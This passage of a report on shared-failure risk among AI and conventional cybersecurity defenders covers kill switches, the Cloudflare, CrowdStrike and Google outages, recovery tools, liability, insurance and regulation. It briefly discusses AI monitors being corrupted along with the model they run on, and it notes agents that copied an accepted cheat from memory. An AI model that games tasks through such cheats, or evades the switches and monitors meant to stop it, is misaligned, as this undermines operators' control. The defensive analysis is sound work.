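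A second defender's method matters more than its brand for catching attacks that the first defender misses. For example, a device that monitors network traffic uses different evidence from a sensor on each computer. It also cannot crash those computers, although it detects less of what happens inside them. Ghanem prefers fixed checks to a second AI model wherever such checks exist, but a fixed check finds only the kind of problem it was designed to find.

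The buyer can then test candidates on the same seeded attacks. The best second defender may not be the one with the best score of its own. Suppose that the present defender misses 59 of 1,000 attacks:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed by the candidate | 40 | 80 |
| Attacks missed by both the candidate and the present defender | 30 | 12 |

X is better alone, but Y is the better addition if either defender can raise an alarm, because Y and the present defender would together miss only 12 attacks. The buyer should make the same comparison for harmless activity that resembles an attack, since Y might catch more attacks by flagging almost everything. The buyer should also ask whether one better defender, or more staff for the present one, would achieve as much for the same money.

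### Checking that the difference lasts

Two defenders that differ today may become more alike. One vendor may switch to the other's foundation model, license the same detection engine or buy the other company. Contracts should therefore require both vendors to announce such changes in advance. The organization should also avoid updating both defenders on the same day.

After each change, the buyer can rerun the 200 attacks it kept in reserve. With the miss rates in the earlier example, about five of these attacks would get past both defenders if the two were still separate. Ten or more would do so by chance only about 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If the defenders had become identical, they would reach that threshold only about three times in four, so a single result below ten doesn't rule this out. Comparing individual cases reveals more than comparing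 totals. If the second defender used to catch five attacks that the first one missed, and now misses all five, it has lost much of its value even if its overall score has improved.

Rare joint outages are much harder to test for. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Even a modest standard, such as showing with 95% confidence that two defenders are down together on fewer than one day in 1,000, would require about 3,000 days without a joint outage. Both products would change many times over those more than eight years. For outages, the buyer therefore has to rely mainly on the inventory of shared components, and update it whenever either vendor changes a supplier.

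## Switching defenders off and restoring systems

Even an organization that chooses its defenders carefully may have to stop one within minutes. A kill switch is a control that immediately stops a defender or one of its functions. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop an AI model during a task, according to The Next Web.

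### What a kill switch must specify

A plan for a kill switch has to name the people who may use it. At least four parties can switch off a defender, or part of one:

| Who | What they can stop | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The defender on its own machines | Knows which interruptions it can tolerate | Sees only its own organization |
| Vendor | A rule, an action or a version, for all customers | Sees the pattern across customers | A mistake reaches all of them |
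| Model provider | A model, for every vendor that rents it | Can act when the fault is in the model | May not know which defenders depend on it |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it order off | Can act when a company refuses | Usually knows least about the systems |

The plan must also specify whether the switch stops one rule, one kind of action, the model or the whole defender. Vendors and providers have to build the narrower options in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, so it switched the model off for everyone.

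The narrowest option that is sure to stop the harm is usually best. If staff don't yet know the cause, they can halt all automatic actions, then turn the harmless ones back on as they learn more.

The faster a defender can do damage, the faster the switch must work. If a hospital can cope with losing 60 computers and its defender wrongly isolates ten a minute, staff have six minutes to stop it. If they need four minutes to notice the pattern and one to decide, the command has one minute to reach every machine. Ghanem recommends measuring this time in regular drills.

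A switch that stops new actions doesn't reverse old ones, so computers the defender has already isolated stay isolated. Some commands may be queued for laptops that are turned off, and the switch has to cancel those. The plan must specify what protects the systems while the defender is off and who decides when to turn it back on.

An attacker who controls the off switch can disable the defender, so it is reasonable to let one person on duty pause one kind of action for an hour but require two people for a full shutdown. Ghanem says only people should decide to disable a security control, but he also accepts that a simple program with fixed rules may trigger an emergency halt. These positions are compatible if a named person has approved the program's thresholds beforehand.

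### A route that does not depend on the defender

If the only off switch is in the defender's console, staff may be unable to reach it. The defender may have isolated the administrator's computer or suspended their account, or the login service may have failed.

Ghanem adds a reason why the last-resort switch must work from outside the model. An attacker who corrupts an AI model also corrupts every check that runs on it, so an AI monitor built on that model might never signal a halt.

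Cloudflare's engineers reach internal systems through the company's own security products, so an outage in those products could lock them out of the tools needed to end it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools.

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare worked out which tools its engineers need to see, diagnose and change the network, then built backup methods of authorizing staff for 18 key services. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. Cloudflare does not report how long they took to gain access, which would be the best evidence that the backup methods work.

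To switch the defender off, a hospital needs only an emergency account with its own password and hardware key, a computer that the defender does not control, and paper instructions. Any use of the account should set off an alarm outside the defender, since attackers will look for the account. Staff can also use the firewall to block the sensors from reaching the vendor's cloud. This stops commands from the vendor, but the sensors may keep applying the rules they already have.

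The hospital should run its drill with the login service disconnected, and choose somebody from the night shift who did not write the instructions.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

A kill switch can itself cause an outage. In the first week of December 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Cloudflare's web application firewall holds the contents of each request in memory while it checks for an attack. To protect more customers with React sites, Cloudflare's engineers began gradually releasing a change that raised the amount the firewall could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

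During the release, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch. The switch sent its commands through the company's global configuration system, which changes every server within seconds. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

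Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects traffic, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and the testing tool used it to run its test rules. The kill switch correctly made the servers skip the "execute" rule, but later code still looked for the results of every rule with that action. On the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the missing results caused an error for each request.

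Cloudflare (2025) says the bug went unnoticed for many years. Staff had used the kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied the switch to an "execute" rule. The newer proxy, written in a language that prevents this type of error, worked normally.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Staff switch the testing tool off |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
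| 08:50 | Automatic alerts; Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

Websites failed if they were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. The fast system spread the repair in a minute, as it had spread the fault, but staff took 21 minutes after declaring the incident to reverse the change.

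A test could have found the bug. Cloudflare's account lists four actions, and the company was running two versions of the proxy, so eight cases would have covered every combination. Vendors should test a kill switch on each kind of rule in each version that customers still run, and repeat the tests when either changes.

Staff also had time to switch the testing tool off on a few servers first, because it was doing no harm. They used an emergency control for this routine task, while they released the larger memory limit, which looked riskier, in stages. Cloudflare says its new release system, Snapstone, can handle control flags like this one.

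In an emergency, even a short trial of a kill switch allows more damage. If a fault is disabling 10,000 machines a minute, trying the switch on a small group for two minutes lets the fault disable another 20,000. If a failure of the switch would disable a million machines, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of that failure is above 2%, assuming that the trial would reveal it. The chance might well be above 2% for an untested switch, but it is probably not for one that staff test every month.

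Gergely points out in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a system for staging every configuration change takes months to build and slows all later work, so it makes little sense for smaller companies. That is fair for most software, but a small vendor whose defender can disconnect hospitals is a different case, because the harm depends on what its customers do rather than on its size.

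### The unprotected interval

A kill switch that works as intended can still cause a correlated failure. If a vendor shuts its defender down everywhere, all its customers lose the same protection at once, and attackers can learn of the shutdown from the vendor's status page.

*The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (Krebs on Security, 2025) reports Cloudflare's estimate that roughly 20% of websites use its services. Some of these sites bypassed Cloudflare during its November outage to stay online. Security experts warned that this may have exposed them to attacks, because Cloudflare normally blocks much of the malicious traffic aimed at them.

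A vendor can leave fewer customers unprotected by stopping the defender only for those whose settings or software trigger the fault. Those customers can keep recording activity while the defender is off, then run the records through it once it works again to look for intruders who got in.

Organizations also have to find the machines where protection never came back. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a dashboard that lists which machines have Defender installed, connected and up to date (Microsoft, *Ignite 2026*, 2026). The dashboard is in the Defender portal, so it is useful after an outage but not during one that affects the portal.

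### What to use instead of a full shutdown

A full shutdown is rarely the only choice. The defender can fall back to fixed rules, which miss most new attacks. It can keep monitoring and raise alarms but leave people to decide what to do. Or the vendor can restore the previous model, which keeps most of the protection.

In a hypothetical case, an AI defender has begun to isolate machines wrongly, which costs its customers a total of $30 million an hour. When it works correctly, it prevents attacks that would cost them $10 million an hour.

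| Choice | Share of attack losses prevented | Attack losses per hour | Losses from wrong actions per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 100% | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Full shutdown | 0% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Fixed rules | 50% | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Observation only | 30% | $7 million | $0 | $7 million |
| Previous model, if it judges correctly | 90% | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
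| Previous model, if it makes the same mistake | 90% | $1 million | $30 million | $31 million |

The previous model is the best choice if it would judge the triggering event correctly and the worst if it would not. In this example, staff should prefer it to fixed rules only if they are at least 83% sure that it would judge correctly. They can often check by running the event through it in observation mode.

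If attackers noticed the gap and attacked five times as hard, a full shutdown would then cost $50 million an hour, more than leaving the faulty defender on. Fixed rules would cost $26 million an hour, still slightly less than leaving it on.

The best first step depends mainly on the cause:

| What is happening | First step | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| The defender crashes machines | Withdraw the update and stop the sensor on machines that still run | Observation only, which does not prevent crashes |
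| Wrong actions begin just after a release | Restore the previous version | Waiting for the vendor to explain the fault |
| Wrong actions begin with no release | Stop that kind of action and make an exception for the event | The previous model, unless a test shows that it judges the event correctly |
| The model is unavailable | Use fixed rules, or a second model that the vendor has already tested | Switching to a model nobody has tried for the task |
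| An attacker has corrupted the model or its memory | Disconnect the model and use fixed rules | The previous model, if it reads the same memory |
| An attacker may control the update pipeline | Cut the defender off from the vendor and rely on another product | Any correction that arrives through that pipeline |
| Nobody knows the cause | Stop automatic actions but keep the alarms | Making several changes at once |

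Organizations need to set up a fallback before an emergency. If the fallback is a set of fixed rules, the rules must already be on the machines, and someone must keep them current. If it is an older model, the provider must still offer that model, and the organization must also restore the instructions and tools that worked with it. If the agent is left running only to observe, enough people must be available to read the alarms, and many organizations don't have them at night.

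### Repairing machines that cannot start

Switching a defender off does not help a machine that crashes before it can receive the command. In July 2024, staff often had to repair such machines by hand. Repairing 2,000 machines at 15 minutes each takes 500 hours of work, so 20 technicians would need 25 hours, not counting travel or delays from missing recovery keys.

Microsoft has since built quick machine recovery, which can do much of this over the network. After several failed starts, the computer enters the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs. It then connects to the internet by cable or supported Wi-Fi, checks Microsoft's recovery service for a fix, installs any it finds, and restarts (Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*). Microsoft's engineers must first find the cause from crash data, then write and test the fix, so the first machines to crash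 cannot be repaired this way until the fix is ready.

The function requires a recent version of Windows 11, and Microsoft leaves it off in the Pro and Enterprise editions until an administrator enables it. Many organizations may therefore discover too late that they never turned it on.

Microsoft is adding other tools for cases that a single downloaded fix cannot solve. Point-in-time restore returns a computer to a snapshot stored on its own disk. *Configuring Point-in-time restore in Windows* (Van der Woude, 2026) reported in August that the feature was generally available and that administrators could manage it through Intune. Because a snapshot includes local files, users who restore one may lose work saved on the machine after it was taken.

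Another function lets a company's management service run its own repairs inside the recovery environment. It needs a network connection and a working login, according to Microsoft's *Recovery Remote Management Overview* (2026). The last resort is Cloud Rebuild, which reinstalls Windows over the internet. Microsoft was still testing it in September (Giret, *Microsoft is Testing New File Removal Options for Windows 11's Cloud Rebuild*, 2026).

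These tools would have shortened the CrowdStrike outage considerably, since the repair was to delete one file. But they make recovery depend on Microsoft's services. Intune failed in Microsoft's November 2026 outage, so an organization still needs a repair drive and recovery keys it can read offline.

### Moving defenders out of the Windows kernel

The better solution is to keep a faulty defender from crashing the computer at all. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released the Windows endpoint security platform for Windows 11, after a private preview planned for July 2025. On this platform, Windows monitors activity in the kernel and reports it to the defender, which runs as an ordinary program and can have Windows block an action. If the defender crashes, the rest of the computer should keep working, and Windows has a way to recover if a protection rule causes problems during startup.

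Few customers benefit yet. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products and the dates their makers have given. Sophos Endpoint and Bitdefender's free antivirus were due by the end of 2026, CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft's Defender in the first quarter of 2027, and the others by mid-2027.

A vendor that adopts the platform may still run code in the kernel. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers have now. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks resources that programs use. A vendor that needs to watch anything else may keep its own kernel component. A buyer should therefore ask which parts of the product will still run in the kernel and whether a fault in them can stop the computer.

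The platform will also make competing defenders increasingly rely on the same Microsoft code instead of their own kernel code, so an error in it could affect all of them at once. The change is probably still worthwhile, because one well-tested component should fail less often than many separate ones, but the inventory of shared parts needs to include the Microsoft code.

### Restart surges

Systems can also fail a second time when they all come back online at the same time, as in Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to Service Control, a system that checks requests against customers' quotas. Engineers released it region by region, but no existing policy used the new code, so the staged release could not reveal its bug. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the feature lacked proper error handling and a flag to switch it off.

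On 12 June a policy change that did use the code spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed. Google Security Operations, which security teams use to look for attacks, was among the services that returned errors. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had deployed a "red-button" switch within 40, according to Cyber Security News.

Most regions recovered within two hours, but a large one in the central United States took longer. As its copies of Service Control restarted, they all queried the same database and overloaded it. Google had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reposted. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, which delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour, according to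 BTW Media's *One policy every region*.

The missing safeguard was randomized exponential backoff. With it, each program that fails to connect waits before trying again, doubles the wait after each failure, and adds a random delay so that the programs don't all retry at the same moment.

Defenders also need to stagger their sensors' attempts to reconnect after an outage. If 100,000 sensors try to reconnect at the same moment to a service that can accept 500 a second, and the rejected ones all retry together every 30 seconds, the last sensor gets through after about 100 minutes. In practice, the overloaded service may accept fewer than 500 a second or crash again. If the sensors spread their first attempts randomly over five minutes, about 333 arrive each second and nearly all connect on the first try.

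An AI defender also returns to a backlog. One that can judge 1,000 alerts an hour and normally receives 800 will have 2,400 waiting after three hours off. It can clear only 200 of these an hour while keeping up with new alerts, so it needs 12 hours to catch up. It should take the most serious new alerts first and not act automatically on old ones, because a machine that looked dangerous three hours ago may since have been repaired. If a model provider's outage caused the gap, every vendor that rents the model will be asking for extra capacity at the same time.

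### Undoing thousands of actions

A mistaken AI defender may leave thousands of separate changes to undo, whereas a bad update is one fault with one correction. If the defender took 6,000 actions over a weekend, such as blocking addresses, quarantining files, isolating machines and suspending accounts, reversing them by hand at two minutes each would take 200 hours.

Software can do most of this if the defender has kept a detailed log. Each entry needs the time, the target, the target's earlier state, the event that triggered the action, the model version and the command that reverses it. Staff must be able to read the log when the defender is off, and the defender should be able to add entries but not change them.

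| Action | What the log must also record | What can go wrong in the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Any block that staff had already set | Staff's own block disappears too |
| Quarantine a file | Its location and permissions, and where the saved copy is | The old file overwrites a newer one |
| Isolate a machine | Its previous network settings | An attacker on the machine gets back in |
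| Suspend an account | Whether the account was active before | Someone who has left the organization regains access |
| Close an alert | The evidence the model saw | The original records have expired |

Staff shouldn't reverse every action. If 2% of the 6,000 actions were correct, a blanket reversal would undo 120 responses to real attacks. Staff can use the log to find and reverse the actions that share the faulty trigger, such as one software update, and check the rest individually. To avoid causing a restart surge themselves, they can start with 50 reversals, confirm that the systems work, and then continue in larger groups.

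Each type of reversal needs a test before the defender has permission to take the action it would undo. Ghanem allows a defender to isolate a production machine without approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Even if 99% of reversals succeed, staff would have to fix 60 of the 6,000 actions, so the test should also show how they will find the failures.

Before turning an AI defender back on, staff should remove what the faulty model wrote into its memory. Deleting a wrong entry is safer than adding a correction next to it, because most of Vaid's agents copied an accepted cheat even when a correction was beside it.

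## Who can require these practices

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary. A vendor decides how slowly to release an update, and a customer decides whether to test an undo command. Each bears the full burden of being careful but receives only part of the benefit.

### Why voluntary care may fall short

In the earlier example, a city has four hospitals, each with 90 emergency patients a day and room for 30 more. Hospitals B, C and D run the same defender, which closes their emergency departments for one day in 10% of years. Hospital A can buy that defender too, or pay $50,000 a year more for an unrelated one that fails just as often. A's department closes equally often either way, so the shared defender is better for A's budget. But that budget doesn't count the patients across the city who have nowhere to go during a closure. They average 36 a year if A buys the shared defender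 and 24 if it buys the unrelated one.

Vendors have similar incentives. Customers can see how quickly a defender catches new attacks, because laboratories and rivals publish comparisons, but they rarely see how carefully a vendor releases its updates. Slowing releases to make them safer therefore makes a vendor look worse to buyers. When an update fails, the contract usually leaves customers with most of the loss, and the customers' passengers or patients have no contract with the vendor.

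Nagaraj and Lee prove that firms in a network remove too little of their own risk when a compromise at one can spread to others. In their model, each firm chooses how much risk to remove, and each further reduction costs more than the last. A firm counts the harm to itself, including harm that spreads outwards and comes back, but not the harm to others. Its shortfall is proportional to its reach, meaning all the routes by which a compromise could travel from it to other firms.

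For example, suppose a supplier finds it worthwhile to remove 40% of its own risk. It passes 5% of its remaining risk to each of its ten customers, and each customer would lose as much as the supplier does. Including the customers' losses increases the harm from each compromise by half, so removing 60% of the risk would be best for the whole group.

In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so meetings and pledges would not change it. Only cutting the links between firms or imposing a minimum standard closes the gap. The model is an imperfect fit for shared defenders, because a bad update reaches every customer directly instead of spreading between them. The vendor is most like the model's well-connected firm, since its mistakes can reach all its customers.

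*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that firms may spend too much on their own protection, because each tries to make attackers choose somebody else, and too little on combining warning signs across organizations. The paper supports the claim about warning signs only by analogy. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) also treats security as a public good that markets undersupply, and proposes a federal system modelled on public health.

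CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Microsoft all tightened their release rules after the outages without a new law, which is the best reply to the case for requiring these practices by law. The July 2024 outage was also expensive for CrowdStrike, whose *Commitments and Contingencies* lists about $178 million of related expenses, after insurance, in the two financial years to January 2026. The company reported another $18 million for the next quarter.

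But the lasting commercial penalty looks small. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the net yearly value of the subscriptions it added in the quarter to July 2026 was 51% higher than a year earlier, and called the quarter the best in its history. Customers may have judged the repaired product good or found it too expensive to leave. Concern for reputation also works best at preventing failures that have already made the news. Apparently no large outage caused by an AI defender's judgement has made the news, so customers have had little reason to demand protection against one.

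### Contracts and courts

Software contracts usually cap what a vendor owes. Delta Air Lines' contract with CrowdStrike limited each side's liability to twice the subscription price and excluded lost revenue, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Vendors have a fair reason to want such caps, because one bad update can harm thousands of customers on the same day, and a vendor that owed them all full compensation might go bankrupt. But a cap also gives a vendor less financial reason to test updates for longer, because it would bear little of its customers' losses.

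Delta is trying to recover more from CrowdStrike than the liability cap allows, and sued it in a Georgia state court in October 2024. The airline had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days that July, affecting at least 1.3 million passengers. American Airlines had largely recovered by the first evening, and United took about three days. Delta puts its loss at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings.

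Both sides accept that the update was faulty, but they disagree about why Delta took so long to recover. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing and "without staged deployments", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta says it had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand, and that its crew-tracking program could not keep up with the backlog of changes. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and say the airline refused their help. Delta says the offers came too late. Other airlines recovered faster, which supports CrowdStrike's explanation for the length of the disruption but doesn't show whether releasing the update was negligent.

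On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass but dismissed several others. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could proceed with much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasized the dismissed claims. The gross negligence claim matters most because it could lift the cap.

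The judge in Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike noted Delta's allegation that a test "on one computer" would have revealed the error, Gizmodo reported. She did not find that the allegation was true. At that stage, a Georgia court dismisses a claim only if it is certain the claim cannot succeed. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta either to lose or to receive a few million dollars, according to 2LT International News. Five million dollars would be 1% of Delta's claimed loss after fuel savings.

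No court has decided who is right. CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that the case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. A win for Delta on gross negligence would show other vendors that a liability cap may not protect them when they skip testing and staging, while a loss would make caps look safe even after a failure of this size.

People without a contract with CrowdStrike have had less success suing it. Passengers sued for negligence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025, ruling that a law deregulating airlines overrides such claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal without giving reasons. A suit by CrowdStrike's investors also failed. The US government has closed its investigation into Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

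European law will be somewhat more favorable to individuals. A new EU directive treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient hurt by a faulty defensive agent might be able to claim under it, but a company that lost revenue could not.

### Why insurers worry about shared defenders

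Insurance works because most customers don't claim in the same year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays $10 million in an average year and more than $20 million only about once in 670 years. Now suppose that 400 of the customers use the same defender and claim only when it fails, so that they all claim at once. The average is still $10 million, but in one year in 100 the insurer pays more than $400 million.

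*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) studies this problem for cloud services, whose failure the EU's insurance authority calls a key scenario for testing insurers. Lopez and Nkameni propose that insurers balance their customers across providers, much as some insurers limit how many buildings they cover in one flood zone. If no more than 100 of the 1,000 customers shared a defender, its failure would bring the year's claims to about $109 million. This limit would protect the insurer more than the sector, because the customers it turned away could keep the same defender and buy insurance elsewhere.

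Their model also separates the provider's outage from the customer's recovery. For a customer with no backup plan, the loss is

a(T + V/2),

where a is the cost of a full day's interruption, T is the length of the provider's outage in days, and V is the time the customer then needs to recover, during which losses fall steadily to zero. For a customer that needed five days to recover after CrowdStrike withdrew its update at 78 minutes, this gives about 2.55 full days of lost business, 98% of it after the withdrawal. Delta's revenue is roughly $170 million a day, so the formula predicts a loss of about $430 million, not far from the $500 million Delta claims after fuel savings. An insurer should therefore ask how quickly a customer can repair its machines, as well as how quickly the vendor can withdraw a bad update.

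The best-known estimates of the total damage came from models in the first days after the outage. Parametrix, which monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of that, because large companies' policies had high deductibles and low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put worldwide insured losses between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Both figures are projections rather than counts of claims paid, and the Parametrix estimate leaves out smaller companies and those outside the United States. Even so, CrowdStrike's reported expenses of about $196 million are less than 4% of the Parametrix estimate.

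Whether a cyber policy pays for an accident depends on its wording. Many policies cover attacks as standard but accidental "system failure" only as an option, and a failure at a supplier often has a separate limit and waiting period. Large claims can also take years to resolve. Southwest Airlines' computers failed in 2016, and a federal court sided with the airline in January 2026 on what counts as a loss under its policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas federal court hands cyber policyholders major win*. United Airlines is in a similar dispute over the CrowdStrike outage. Its insurer argues that other parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

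AI makes it less clear what an insurance policy covers. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, not cyber policies, but they show that some insurers want to avoid the risk. A mistake by an AI defender could also fall outside a cyber policy's definitions of both an attack and a system failure. If the defender isolates a hospital's scanners by mistake, nobody has attacked the hospital, and the insurer may argue that no system failed because the software ran as built. A buyer should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the policy covers such a mistake before one happens.

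Insurers could in principle encourage better practices by charging less to customers who can show they follow them. A discount can reward a customer for keeping good backups, which the customer controls, but no single customer can make a vendor release its updates in stages. An insurer that covers many of the vendor's customers has more influence, though *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers have so far struggled to solve such coordination problems in cybersecurity.

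### What the law can demand

The strongest binding rules are in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, and test changes to their systems. For services that support critical functions, they also need an exit plan and the right to audit the supplier. These rules give a European bank a legal reason to demand much of the inventory of shared dependencies.

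DORA also lets European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. A supplier may refuse a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can then make financial firms stop using the service.

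The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which sell security products and give customers access to foundation models. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any specialist security vendor such as CrowdStrike. Supervisors can therefore examine some of the companies behind shared defenders, but mainly those that are also large cloud providers.

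The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, which applies only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. The financial regulators can set binding rules for these suppliers' services to the financial sector, including rules on managing changes, mapping dependencies and reporting incidents, and can direct the suppliers to act. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and a parliamentary committee was pressing it to do so.

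The EU's AI Act probably has little effect on an agent used only for cyber defense. The Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A defensive agent that also evaluated employees' performance could still be high-risk. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so it can indirectly affect a defensive agent built on one of these models.

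The United States has more guidance than binding rules. Federal bank regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, and banks must report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Hospitals must have contingency plans for their electronic records. After the outages of November 2026, Senator Mark Warner pointed to the speed at which AI finds flaws, and a new House bill took up the same concern, according to Stanciuc. The bill would be binding only if it became law. CISA's December call for faster containment is not binding either, and it encourages organizations to let defenders act sooner rather than more cautiously.

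The following table compares how these rules treat staged releases.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it ask for staged releases? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Requires controlled, tested changes, but sets no stages |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers the Treasury has designated | Requires change management, but sets no stages |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Makers of software sold in the EU, including antivirus | No; requires security updates that users can postpone |
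| US bank incident rule | Banks and their service providers | No; requires notice of serious incidents |
| CISA's joint guidance | Nobody | Yes |
| Microsoft's vendor rules | Vendors that want to keep their membership | Yes |

Of the two entries that recommend or require staging, one is advice and the other is the membership terms of a private company, Microsoft. Microsoft can enforce its terms quickly, but it competes with the vendors it judges, and outsiders can't easily check its decisions.

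Even a binding rule may fall on the wrong party. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks of its own activities, which is often untrue of a bank using somebody else's AI. They would keep the firm using the AI primarily responsible but give developers and vendors duties that match what each knows and can prevent. (Microsoft funded their research project.) They also argue that supervisors who mainly review events afterwards will act too late when AI acts by itself.

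None of these rules directly limits how many organizations may depend on one defender. Competition authorities can block mergers, but they usually consider prices and choice, not shared failures. They may soon have a relevant case, because CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Zscaler, another large security company, for about $43.9 billion (secwatch.observer, *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal*, 2026). If the deal closes, a customer that chose the two for variety would have one vendor. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that any charge supervisors impose for relying on a shared model should rise with the concentration of that reliance, because a bigger target attracts more attacks.

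### A checklist for buyers and supervisors

Logs of past releases are better evidence of what a vendor does than its written policy. A buyer or supervisor can pick three recent releases at random, including an urgent one, and ask for the logs of each.

| Practice | Evidence that would prove it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of dependencies | Dated list with exact model versions, feeds and login services; notices of recent changes | Buyer, with entries from the vendor and model provider |
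| Testing for joint failures | Case-by-case results for both defenders on the same secret attacks and look-alikes | Buyer or industry group |
| Staged releases | Time, group size and health checks for each stage, and one release that the checks stopped | Vendor |
| Representative canary group | Breakdown by operating system, hardware, industry and customer | Vendor |
| Control of urgent releases | Share of releases that took the urgent route, with the written reason for each | Vendor |
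| Control of model changes | Fixed version in the contract; comparison of old and new versions on the same cases | Vendor and model provider |
| Action envelope | Signed list of permitted actions, and a test in which the defender tried a forbidden one and failed | Buyer |
| Caps and protected systems | Result of a drill that exceeded the cap | Buyer |
| Breaker across customers | Trip threshold, test results and the night-time staff rota | Vendor |
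| Behaviour without the model | Record of a test with the model disconnected | Buyer and vendor |
| Kill switch | Time from decision to last machine stopped, measured with the login service down | Buyer for its own machines, vendor for all customers |
| Recovery | Time to repair a sample of machines that could not start, using offline keys | Buyer |
| Undoing actions | Success rate of a bulk reversal, and a list of the failures | Buyer and vendor |
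| Insurance and liability | Written answers on accidents, supplier failures and wrong actions by AI | Insurer and vendor |

Vendors hold much of this evidence and may call it confidential. A large buyer can make access a condition of the contract, and smaller ones can ask through an industry group or accept a report from an independent auditor who has seen the logs. A financial supervisor can require a bank to obtain the evidence, or demand it directly from a designated supplier. If a vendor will not show the records to anyone, the buyer should plan as if the vendor does not follow the practice, delaying its updates where the settings allow it and giving its defensive agent fewer powers.
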